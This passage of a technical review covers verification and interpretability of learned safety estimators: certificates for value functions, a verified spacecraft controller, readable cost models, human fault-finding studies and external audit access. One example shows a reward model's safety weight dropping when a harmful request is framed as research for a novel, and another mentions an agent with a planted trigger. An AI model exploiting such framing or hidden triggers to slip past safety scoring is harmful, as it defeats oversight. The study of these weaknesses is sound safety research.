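This proof applies to a learned function, but it certifies less than the formula's two inclusions suggest. The true value is never above zero, so if the error is at most 0.1, Ŵ never exceeds 0.1 and the outer set {Ŵ ≤ 0.1} is the whole region. The proof can therefore show that the object can reach the target from some states, but it can't show that the target is out of reach from any state. That may be enough if the target is a charging station, but not if it is a danger zone, because the proof can't certify any state as safe.

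Discounting also limits how far from the target the proof can certify a state. The cost is never lower than −0.5, so a state T seconds from the target has a value no lower than −0.5e⁻ᵀ. With an error bound of 0.1, the proof could certify only states within about 1.6 seconds of the target, even for a perfect network.

Another gap occurs at the edge of the region. An object at position 2.5 that is moving outwards leaves the region immediately, so its value depends on states that the solver never examined. Solanki and colleagues note that a value function without a time limit also needs a bound on the error at the boundary, but they report only the residual check.

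### Certificates for random systems

The proofs described so far assume that an action always has the same result. For a system with random outcomes, a developer can use a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) studies a type of supermartingale that can prove claims about events that recur forever.

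Suppose a robot must never keep running forever on a low battery without visiting its charger. Let A be the states with a low battery and B the states at the charger. A certificate is a function W, unrelated to the value in the previous section, that meets these conditions:

- The robot starts in a set I and stays there with probability 1.
- W is never negative in I.
- In A but outside B, the expected value of W falls by at least a fixed amount ε at each step.
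- Outside both A and B, the expected value of W doesn't rise.

Each low-battery step lowers W by at least ε on average, and only a visit to the charger can raise it. Since W can't drop below zero, the robot can't have infinitely many low-battery steps without returning to the charger infinitely often.

Abate and colleagues prove that a value function can supply W if the reward is suitable. One reward design pays 1 whenever the system is in B or in a state from which it will never enter A or B again. If V is the policy's discounted value under this reward, then

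$$W=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-V$$

is a valid certificate. In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at 100, halves at each step and receives random noise of up to 0.1. The claim is that it settles between −1 and 1 without first dropping below −1, which takes at most seven steps. With γ = 0.99, W is about 6.8 when the number is seven steps from settling, 5.9 at six steps and zero once it has settled.

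That reward requires knowing where the policy will stay forever, which is usually unrealistic. A second design requires only the specification. It gives a reward in B and a penalty in the part of A outside B, and it discounts only the steps on which the system receives either.

Both theorems assume that the policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. They also require a uniform bound on the expected time to reach the rewarded states from A, or on the expected number of A-steps before B. A robot that fails once in a million runs therefore has no such certificate, however good its value function is. But a developer doesn't have to verify these assumptions separately. If a solver shows that W meets the conditions in the list, the guarantee holds regardless of how the developer found W.

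For a pure safety claim, such as "the robot never hits anyone", the value function W contributes very little. Let A be the set of states after a collision, which the robot can never leave, and let B be empty. If the set I included a state in A, W would have to keep falling by ε forever, which is impossible. The set I must therefore exclude every collision, and since the robot never leaves I, this set alone proves safety. Finding it is the hard part, and Abate and colleagues leave that outside the scope of their paper.

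The test of the theorems used a 20-by-20 grid in which a third of attempted moves slip sideways. For each of eight specifications, it compared a policy that satisfies the specification with one that doesn't. The value functions were computed exactly, and the conditions were checked at every reachable state. All eight satisfying policies produced valid certificates, and the other eight failed the check. PRISM, an established program for verifying finite random systems, computed a success probability of 1 for the satisfying policies and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the others.

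These results confirm the theorems but don't yet provide a new capability, since PRISM can already solve problems of this size. The method would be more useful for continuous systems, where a neural network has to approximate the value, but small approximation errors could then cause problems. In the example with the settling number, W should stay at exactly zero after the number has settled. If the network's output rises from 0.001 to 0.002 there, W breaks the last condition even though the policy is safe.

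### What verification cost for a spacecraft

A proof about a neural controller has to cover the controller and its certificate together. Mandal, Amir and colleagues did this in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) for a simulated spacecraft docking with another. The state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The craft must reach the docking area without exceeding a speed limit that decreases as the craft approaches.

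The certificate is a learned function that is low at the starting states and high at unsafe ones. At every low-valued state outside the docking area, the controller's action must reduce the function's value by at least a fixed amount. The value therefore never rises to an unsafe level, and because it can't keep falling forever, the craft must eventually dock. The certificate combines a barrier function with a Lyapunov function, the kind used to prove that a system eventually reaches its goal.

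The training loop resembles the braking example, but it retrains both networks, the controller and the certificate. A verifier called Marabou searches for states that break the conditions, and the researchers add points near each counterexample to the training data before retraining. The loop repeats until Marabou finds no more counterexamples or 12 hours have passed.

The controller had two hidden layers of 20 units, and the certificate had two of 30. Mandal and colleagues chose the smallest networks for which the loop finished in a reasonable time. In earlier simulations, without any proof, a controller with two layers of 64 units docked safely in all 4,000 trials, while one with two layers of 32 units did so in only 5 percent. A developer may therefore have to choose between a larger network with a good test record and a smaller one that a solver can verify.

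Larger networks are harder to verify because each unit is either active or inactive, with a different formula for each case. The main condition contains the controller once and the certificate twice, for the current state and the next. Together they have 160 units, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Solvers rule out most of these without checking each one, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

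The standard version of the certificate succeeded only once, for the smallest starting area. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the certificate's values in the docking area and in unsafe states instead of having the network learn them. This allowed proofs for starting positions up to 3 metres from the centre in each direction, but at 4 and 5 metres every attempt ran out of time.

Splitting the task into stages extended the range. Each new controller only has to guide the craft to an area that an earlier certificate covers, and a simple rule selects the active controller. With five stages, the verification covered starting positions up to 11 metres from the centre in each direction and took a little over nine hours. The gain is large, but the system still has only four state variables and simple dynamics with an exact formula for the next state.

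### Repairing a critic and verifying during training

In the spacecraft proof, the learned certificate has to be correct throughout the region. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a method that demands less of the critic. Their critic estimates the lowest safety margin that the policy will reach in a run, with negative values for unsafe runs. The method works as follows:

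1. A verifier finds starting states from which the policy becomes unsafe.
2. The developer retrains the critic until it gives those states negative scores.
3. The developer retrains the policy until the critic gives them scores of zero or above.
4. If runs from those states are still unsafe, steps 2 and 3 repeat. Otherwise, the verifier searches for new counterexamples.

The critic saves time in step 3 because the developer can use its estimate instead of simulating a full run after each small change to the policy. If the verifier can find every kind of counterexample and eventually finds none, the policy is safe for all the starting states. The proof covers only the policy, so the critic may still be badly wrong about states that never appeared as counterexamples. A developer shouldn't reuse it as a runtime filter without checking it separately.

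The process may also never finish. Boetius and Leue describe a loop in which the critic forgets an old counterexample while learning a new one, and the policy then returns to its original unsafe behaviour. Keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this particular loop. Boetius and Leue propose the algorithm but do not test it, so the amount of computation it needs in practice is unknown.

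Verification can also supply a training signal. Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an on-off cost gives no warning in states close to a violation. They define safety properties, which identify actions that may be dangerous in certain states, and measure how much of a region of states the policy violates them in. For example, a property might forbid driving forward when an obstacle is less than 30 centimetres ahead. If the policy would drive forward in 4 percent of that region, it receives a penalty even if it hasn't hit anything.

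Exact verification is too slow to repeat throughout training, so Marzari and colleagues estimate this share from samples, with a probabilistic guarantee like the one for Lin and Bansal's sampled safe sets. The estimate is a share of the region, not a probability of harm. They report fewer unsafe states and better performance than existing methods on standard benchmarks and in real robot navigation.

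### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof about future behaviour depends on a model of how the system moves. The braking proof assumes a deceleration of 2 m/s². If a wet floor halves that, stopping from 6 m/s takes 18 metres instead of 9, and the robot can satisfy the rule x ≥ v²/4 and still be unable to avoid a crash. The developer could instead prove safety for every deceleration of at least 1 m/s², which gives the rule x ≥ v²/2. This rule is safe on the wet floor, but it makes the robot keep twice the distance on a dry one. Tan and colleagues state that provable guarantees are impossible if the dynamics are a complete black box, and suggest models with some unknown parameters as a compromise.

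The computation needed for a proof also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10,000 boxes for the double integrator, 100 million for the spacecraft and 10²⁴ for a system with 12 variables. A solver doesn't always need this many boxes, because it can often handle large ones at once, but the worst case still grows exponentially. A camera image has thousands of pixel values, so developers can instead prove things about a simplified state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The proof then depends on the vision system measuring that distance correctly.

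Finally, a proof doesn't close the specification gap. If the definition of "unsafe" is wrong, the proof certifies the wrong property. For example, if the braking robot has forks but x measures the distance from its body, the proof doesn't cover the forks. Developers can guard against small mistakes by making the unsafe set larger than necessary. Mandal and colleagues did this when they replaced a curved speed limit with straight-line approximations that the verifier could handle. A larger set doesn't help if the definition omits a hazard entirely, such as a person who can walk into the robot's path.

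For a chat assistant, all three problems are severe. There is no accurate model of how users will respond, the number of possible conversations is enormous, and the only available definition of "unsafe" may be a learned cost model. A solver might prove that small changes to the cost model's numerical input can't change whether it classifies a particular reply as safe. If the cost model classifies a harmful reply as safe, the proof would only show that it makes the same mistake on every nearby input.

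## Can the estimator be built so that people can read it?

A test or a proof checks an estimator against a definition of harm that someone has already written down. A person who could follow how the estimator computes its scores might notice that the definition leaves something out, but nobody can follow that computation by looking at the weights of a large neural network.

Developers can build the estimator so that a person can follow its computation, for example as a sum of three named parts, or they can keep an opaque estimator and add an explanation afterwards. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the second approach for a shield that lists the safe actions at each step. The shield's tables don't show why an action is safe or unsafe, so the method supplies the reasons separately.

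An explanation added to a cost estimator can misdescribe a correct estimator or make a faulty one seem correct. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) warns that its own explanation methods may miss problems and give engineers a false sense of security. If the estimator is instead built as a sum of named parts, people can see exactly how it calculates the cost, although a part's name may not match what it measures.

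### One estimate per hazard

The simplest readable design gives each hazard its own cost critic and adds up the results:

$$Q_C(s,a)=\sum_k Q_k(s,a)$$

One Q_k might predict collisions with people and another collisions with shelves. The idea comes from reward decomposition, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as splitting the reward and the predicted future reward into named parts that sum to the total. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2025) shows a typical output, a chart that compares two robot speeds by the gain or loss in each of four reward types.

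Splitting the estimate need not harm learning. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that agents learned comparably well with and without the split in a simulated highway task. This was a sanity check on reward, so it doesn't show how accurate a split cost critic would be.

The parts add up correctly only if they all predict costs under the same policy. Suppose a robot can swerve into a shelf, at a cost of 4, or drive on into a person, also at a cost of 4. If each critic's training target assumes the action that is best for its own hazard, the shelf critic assumes that the robot drives on and the person critic assumes that it swerves. Both output 0, so the total is 0 although either action costs 4. In general,

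$$\sum_k\min_a Q_k(a)\;\le\;\min_a\sum_k Q_k(a)$$

so this mistake always pushes the total towards too little risk. The remedy is to choose the next action once and use it in every critic's target. Separate hazard critics that each assume the safest policy for one hazard have the same fault. They can rate a state as feasible for the person and feasible for the shelf when no policy avoids both.

In two recent systems, the split is less exact than it looks. One is *DriveZero* (2026), a system for automated driving whose critic has eight channels, although its policy trains on a single total. Part of that total is the product of six driving-quality scores, and there is no natural way to divide a product among its factors. If two scores are 0.5 and the rest are 1, the product is 0.25, and the two low scores jointly cause the shortfall of 0.75. *DriveZero* divides this shortfall by a fixed rule,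 so the resulting channels partly reflect the rule.

*SafeDiSTL* (2026) splits cost by agent instead of by hazard. It trains one predictor for individual agents and another for the team average. A training penalty encourages the average of the individual estimates to match the team estimate, but the network's design doesn't guarantee it, so a reviewer should check directly. If three agents' estimates average 2 and the team estimate is 5, the individual estimates account for less than half of the team estimate.

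### A split that exposes an ignored variable

An estimator can also have one part per input variable. As an illustration, let a warehouse robot's risk score be the percentage chance of hitting a person within ten seconds, split into speed, distance and visibility:

| Situation | Speed | Distance | Visibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit aisle, 1.5 m/s, person 4 m away | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
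| Dark aisle, 0.8 m/s, person 1.5 m away | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Dark aisle, 1.5 m/s, person 4 m away | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The split shows that the whole increase between the first two totals comes from distance, and that the visibility part is unchanged. A reviewer who saw only the totals would be satisfied, because the score is higher in the dark. The third row confirms the problem, since turning off the lights at the same speed and distance leaves the total at 3.0. Perhaps the estimator didn't learn to count darkness because the recordings contained no accidents in the dark.

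The third row would have revealed the fault without any split. The split helps by showing the reviewer which test to run, which matters more with 30 variables than with three.

An estimator that adds up a separate part for each variable loses accuracy when variables interact. Suppose the true risk is 1 percent for a slow robot in the light, 2 percent for a fast one in the light, 2 percent for a slow one in the dark, and 15 percent for a fast one in the dark, which can't stop within the distance it can see. A sum that gets the first three right must give 3 percent for the fourth. Adding a joint term for speed and visibility fixes this, but with ten variables there are 45 such pairs to read. Using a separate critic for each hazard avoids the problem, because each critic can use all the inputs together. However, each critic is then opaque, and splitting the score by hazard would not have shown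 that visibility was missing.

### Rules learned from demonstrations

A rule such as "stay below 0.3 m/s within 2 metres of a person" is easier to read than a neural network. Inverse constraint learning is meant to infer such limits from a careful expert's behaviour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Scobee and Sastry with the goal of finding the smallest set of constraints that best explains the expert's demonstrations. It credits Malik and colleagues with a version based on how likely the demonstrations are under a given constraint.

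*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a procedure that alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The second trains a classifier c to separate the states that this policy visits from those that the expert visits:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\;J(\hat\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)$$

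Here J(π, c) is the total of c over a policy's runs, π̂ is the trained policy and π_E is the expert's policy. If the trained policy takes a rewarding shortcut that the expert avoids, the classifier marks the shortcut as forbidden.

Several constraints can explain the same behaviour. A driver who goes around a wet patch may be following the rule "no wet floors", "keep out of the east aisle" or "stay 2 metres from the loading door". Or the driver may be following no rule and just dislike skidding, which belongs in the reward. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) lists this ambiguity as a limitation, and adds that an imperfect expert's demonstrations may lead to the wrong constraint. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a standard method for unconstrained problems determines the reward except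 for changes that cancel out over time. That guarantee fails when a safety constraint actively restricts the expert, because a penalty in the reward can produce the same behaviour as the constraint.

Methods therefore treat the reward as known, and when several sets of constraints still fit the expert's behavior, they choose the smallest, which can miss real hazards. If an uncovered pit lies where no delivery route goes, the expert takes the same path with or without a rule against entering it, so the smallest set omits that rule and the learned estimator treats the pit as safe.

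One-class decision trees make the opposite error and exclude some safe actions. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) uses trees that enclose the expert's data in boxes, each with lower and upper limits on some of the variables. One box might be "speed from 0 to 1.2 m/s, distance to people at least 0.8 m". The tree treats everything outside the boxes as an anomaly, including safe actions that the expert never needed.

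Readers can also mistake what a learned constraint describes. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that inverse constraint learning recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, not the obstacle itself. In the earlier braking example, inverse constraint learning would learn x < v²/4 instead of x < 0, and the learned condition holds only for that robot's brakes.

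Researchers first built tree-structured estimators for rewards. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) learned trees from human preferences and used them to look for faults. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applied such trees to flying. A reader can trace each score through a series of yes-or-no questions. *ILCL* (2025) extends constraint learning to temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and timing.

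Temporal logic is precise but not always easy to read. For example, an earlier system learned a formula that in effect means that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, the speed v_y must stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, y must fall below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. Readability matters because a person has to judge whether this is the right rule, even if a solver can check whether a system obeys it.

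The clearest measurement of what readable constraints cost in accuracy comes from text. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, put several linear limits on features taken from inside a language model. A text counts as safe only if it stays within every limit, so a reader can see which limit an unsafe text breaks. They compared this "safety polytope" with an ordinary neural network that has the same number of parameters:

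| Language model | Polytope accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% |

On Llama2-7B, the polytope made about three times as many errors as the ordinary network. A deeper network with five extra layers did worse than the ordinary one in all three cases and no better than the polytope in two, so how much accuracy the polytope loses depends on the network it is compared with. The polytope is also only partly readable, because its training labels were only "safe" and "unsafe", and the researchers matched its limits to kinds of harm afterwards.

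### Cost models with named concepts

A concept bottleneck fixes the names before training. The model first scores concepts that people chose, then calculates its output from those scores alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model of this kind:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

Here c_k is the score of answer y on concept k, and w_k is the concept's weight for prompt x. The ten concepts include helpfulness, truthfulness, verbosity and safety.

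The weights are visible, but they are set separately for each prompt by a network that nobody can read. For example, a harmful answer might score 6 for helpfulness and −8 for safety. If the user asks for it directly and the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the total is −2.4. If the user presents the same request as research for a novel and the weights change to 0.7 and 0.2, the total is +2.6. A reviewer can see that the safety weight fell by two thirds, which would not be visible in an opaque model, but cannot see why it fell.

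The concept scores also need checking. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so the "safety" score reflects one language model's judgement. Because the reward model learns its concepts and preferences at the same time, training can improve its preference predictions by putting useful information in the wrong concept score. For example, a "readability" score could come to carry information about harm.

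Laguna and colleagues tested which concept labels to collect first. Choosing the labels expected to be most informative improved concept accuracy faster than choosing at random, while accuracy in predicting preferences stayed about the same. This compares ways of collecting labels, so it doesn't measure how much the bottleneck reduces performance compared with an opaque model.

*SafetyAnalyst* (2024) applies a similar design to judging whether a prompt is safe to answer. It lists who might be affected, what harms and benefits might follow, and how likely, extensive and immediate they are. A formula then combines the list into a verdict, using weights that developers can see and adjust. Human annotators broadly agreed that the listed harms and benefits were plausible, and the paper reports strong results on classifying prompts. However, a plausible list can still omit an important harm, which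 the formula then can't take into account. An older, related method, the rule-based reward, scores an answer by which items on a written list of rules it satisfies.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also look for readable parts in the internal signals of a trained model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites these signals as a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at once, and then reconstructs the original signals from them. If the reconstruction is good, researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

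Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the first half of such a network inside a reward model called SARM. They discard the later layers of the language model and calculate the reward as a weighted sum of the active features. GPT-4o then names each feature from texts that activate it. Four of the features and their weights are:

| Feature name | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
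|---|---|
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |

In this table, if the first and last features are equally active, the bonus for calculations cancels 91 percent of the penalty for harmful advice. That may be acceptable in a general reward model, but it would be a reason to test a cost model on harmful answers that contain calculations.

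The features' names are less reliable than the arithmetic that combines the features into a score. The feature named "ethical considerations" also activates on a stock closing line that invites further questions, and the one named "derogatory and offensive" also activates on tips for living under an alias. GPT-4o's explanations still describe both features as consistent. The number of features also makes the estimator harder to read. With the paper's settings, the 8-billion-parameter version has about 65,000, and up to 192 can contribute to a single score.

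SARM scored 73.6 overall on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an opaque model. On the safety questions, which matter more for a cost estimator, SARM scored 91.3 against 94.2, so it made about 50% more errors.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, leave the reward model as it is and use a sparse autoencoder only to explain it. They trained the reward model on safety preferences, which makes it a close relative of a cost model. To find features related to safety, they compare how active each one is in preferred and rejected answers:

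$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

where h⁺ and h⁻ are a feature's total activity in the two groups and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. The top feature, number 1472, scores 0.59.

GPT-4o describes that feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. But by the formula, a score of 0.59 means that the feature is at least 3.9 times as active in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones. The feature may respond to the subject of discrimination, including in answers that condemn it. Either way, a reviewer who relied only on the description would misunderstand what the feature does.

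Shi and colleagues also had people and GPT-4o rate how relevant 500 randomly chosen features were to safety. The ratings were identical for more than 80 percent of the features and never differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. This supports using GPT-4o to sort features, but agreement on relevance doesn't show that the descriptions of the features are right.

Better evidence comes from using the features to clean the training data. When the researchers removed the 4 percent of preference pairs that scored lowest on the safety features and retrained, safety accuracy rose from 92.3 to 94.2 percent in a small model and from 94.9 to 96.5 percent in a larger one. Removing 4 percent at random gave 93.0 and 94.3 percent. The features therefore carry information about safety, although the researchers tried five amounts and 4 percent worked best.

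### Does the score respond when the concept changes?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the estimator really uses. Reviewers can test this by changing one thing the explanation names, keeping everything else the same, and checking how the score changes.

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature in SARM by a constant. Rewards for safe answers to safety questions rose, while rewards for the remaining answers hardly changed overall. The rise was partly inevitable, because SARM's reward is a weighted sum, and raising a positive weight raises the reward wherever the feature is active. The useful finding is that the feature was active mainly on safe answers to safety questions. But the remaining answers included both harmful answers to safety questions and answers on every other subject, so the small overall change could hide an unwanted rise in rewards for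 the harmful ones.

Changing the text itself is a harder test. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model rewrites an answer to make one attribute worse while changing the others as little as possible. The paper uses the rewrites as training data, but a reviewer could use the same technique to test a cost model. If a rewrite changes a safe drug dose to a dangerous one, both the "medical harm" concept and the total cost should rise. If only the total rises, the model is detecting the danger through something other than that concept, so the concept score doesn't explain the increase. If only the concept rises, the weights are keeping the danger from showing in the total. Such rewrites are approximate, according to the paper, so people should check that nothing else changed.

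The reverse test changes the wording but not the harm. It is needed because, according to *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a cost model can penalise alarming words regardless of context. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a simple screening step for text classifiers that requires no rewriting. It compares the model's error rate on examples where a surface cue contradicts the correct label with its error rate on examples without the cue. Suppose a cost model flags 30 of 200 safe answers that contain the word "kill", as in ending a computer process, and 10 of 200 safe answers that don't. If the word had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The two groups may differ in other ways, so rewriting is the stronger test.

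### Do people find more errors?

All of these designs assume that people will notice visible faults. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers claiming that temporal logic is interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

They then tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 cases from a capture-the-flag game and judged whether a set of rules would always keep the agent out of harm and let it win. On average, people chose the right one of three possible answers 45 percent of the time. Showing the rules as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People were usually right when the rules were valid, but usually wrong when the rules allowed the agent to lose. They were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

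That bias towards approval is a serious problem for a safety review, since missing an unsafe rule is the worst mistake a reviewer can make. But the task was demanding, because people had to consider every plan the rules allowed, which a solver is much better suited to do.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from two experiments with 705 people in total. In the first, people classified ten emails as fraudulent or legitimate with help from a model that misclassified two of them. Some saw only the model's verdict, and others also saw six concepts, such as "time pressure".

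| | Verdict only | Verdict and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all emails | 81% | 83% |
| Correct when the model was wrong | 55% | 68% |

The concepts made little difference overall. They did help people notice emails the model had got wrong, but the evidence for this only just passed the usual statistical threshold. Even with the concepts, people misjudged about a third of those emails. Across both experiments, the benefits depended on the task being difficult for people, the concepts being easy to identify, and people changing the concepts to see what happened. Six concepts are also far easier to inspect than SARM's 192 active features.

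*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports another experiment, in which people tried to find a fault planted in the data, a set of missing values. They did better with either of two kinds of explanation than with the prediction alone. One was a generalized additive model, which is readable by construction, like the sum of terms for speed, distance and visibility. The other was SHAP, which divides an opaque model's prediction among its inputs afterwards. People did less well with LIME, which approximates the model with a simpler one near a single case, than with these two. The experiment showed no clear advantage for models that are readable by construction. People also had to look at many cases together to find this fault, because a few didn't contain enough evidence.

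The evidence for readable cost estimators all comes from experiments on other kinds of models. Laguna and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all studied reward models, and none of the three had people search for planted errors.

Researchers already have designs for a direct test. *ASQ-IT* (2023) made a faulty driving agent from a normal one and one that tries to hit other cars, with a trigger event switching between them. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) plants faults, such as a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high, and judges explanations by whether they help with the repair. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares explanations with letting people watch the robot act, which is the right comparison for a reviewer who could run rollouts instead.

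To test whether split scores help people find faults in a cost critic, a developer could delete every accident in the dark from the training data. One group of reviewers would then look for the fault using total scores and rollouts, and a second group would also see the split scores. If the split scores raised the success rate from 55 to 68 percent, as the concepts did for wrongly classified emails, the experiment would need about 220 independent judgements per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

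## What must an external reviewer see and do?

An external reviewer is a person or body, independent of the developer, that judges the safety claim. The reviewer can use scores and rollouts only if the developer provides them. Some developers might share the estimator, its training data and its test history, while others might only let the reviewer watch the robot work.

### What each level of access allows

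| The reviewer sees | What this allows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behaviour only | Counting collisions or harmful replies | Whether the estimator works |
| Estimator scores on inputs the reviewer chooses | Comparing scores with outcomes, changing one input at a time | What the developer trained on and counted as harm |
| Weights, training data, labelling rules and logs | Searching for errors directly, attempting a proof, finding gaps in the data | Hazards that nobody has thought of |

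In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call the first level black-box access. White-box access adds the weights and internal signals, and "outside-the-box" access adds the data, documents and internal test results. Seeing the estimator's scores would count as grey-box access, because they are only one of many internal signals.

They argue that black-box access hides the parts of a system, so a reviewer can't study a filter separately. Suppose two robots each hit someone in one run out of 1,000. The first robot's policy proposes a dangerous action in one run out of 1,000, and its filter never catches any. The second robot's policy proposes one in every tenth run, and its filter catches 99 percent of them. The robots behave the same in tests, but if a dirty camera disables its filter, the second robot will hit someone in one run out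 of 10.

White-box access also makes the search for errors faster. To find dangerous states with low scores, a reviewer needs to know how the score responds to each input. A reviewer who can only query the estimator needs about 31 queries per search step if it has 30 inputs, and about a million if it reads a million pixels. With the weights, the reviewer can compute the same information in a single backward pass through the network.

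A reviewer could find different problems in the training data and documents, for example that the recordings contain no accidents in the dark, or that the people who labelled harmful replies all came from one country. Casper and colleagues add that internal test results help auditors choose tests that the developer hasn't already run.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because such access yields results from the actual system and carries fewer risks than stronger access. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who argue only that black-box access isn't enough. For a robot that uses its estimator to block actions, the reviewer needs at least the estimator's scores.

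According to Casper and colleagues, the publicly known external audits of leading AI systems as of January 2024 had relied on black-box access and limited documents. With that access, no auditor could have tested a cost model separately from the assistant it was used to train.

### Secrecy and security

Developers object that wider access could leak trade secrets or a model that others could misuse. Some also say it is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated and note that developers have another motive for limiting access, because an audit could reveal faults that damage their reputation or make them legally liable.

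One proposal is to give auditors remote access so they can run tests on the weights without copying them. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model, and the developer would run them on the real one. But withholding the weights doesn't always protect them, because someone may be able to reconstruct them from other outputs. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process in which developers can object to particular requests and someone rules on the objections.

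Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in a similar way. Contracts can add confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit employees. However, they are unsure whether developers could enforce confidentiality on auditors as effectively as on staff without outside legal support.

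The security concern is stronger for a chat assistant's cost model than for a warehouse robot's critic, because an attacker with a copy of the cost model could search privately for harmful replies that it scores as safe. That is a good reason to keep the model on the developer's premises, but it doesn't justify denying the reviewer access to it there.

### What AMLAS requires of a learned component

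Engineers often present safety evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how to build one for a learned component in six stages. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt these stages to reinforcement learning and call the result AMLAS-RL:

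1. Define the component's role and the system's safety requirements.
2. Translate those requirements into requirements for the learned component.
3. Write plans for training, internal testing and verification.
4. Train the component and run the internal tests.
5. Have a separate team carry out the verification plan.
6. Test the component within the whole system, and log its failures.

The main change in AMLAS-RL is to the third stage, where the original method produces datasets. A reinforcement learning system generates its own data as it acts, so AMLAS-RL produces plans instead. The verification team writes its own plan, which the developers can't see while they build the system.

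Imrie and colleagues apply the method to a simulated delivery vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. The verification team tested it from 500 random layouts and from 250 starting positions close to the obstacle:

| | Required | Developers' tests | Random layouts | Starts near obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
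| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the planning stage. This illustrates why someone other than the developer should choose some of the tests.

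An external reviewer would still object that the tests don't show that the vehicle meets two of its requirements. It must not stay in an unsafe zone for more than 20 steps, but the tests report an average, and individual stays could be much longer. It must also succeed in at least 60 percent of missions. It succeeded in 60.8 percent of 500 test missions, which shows with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is at least about 57 percent.

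The printed formulas also contain two apparent mistakes. The reward formula subtracts a cost of −10 for a collision, which would give the vehicle 10 extra points for crashing. The formulas for an automated check swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so, as written, they require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. The vehicle's results suggest that the software itself is correct, but a reviewer would need to read the code to be sure.

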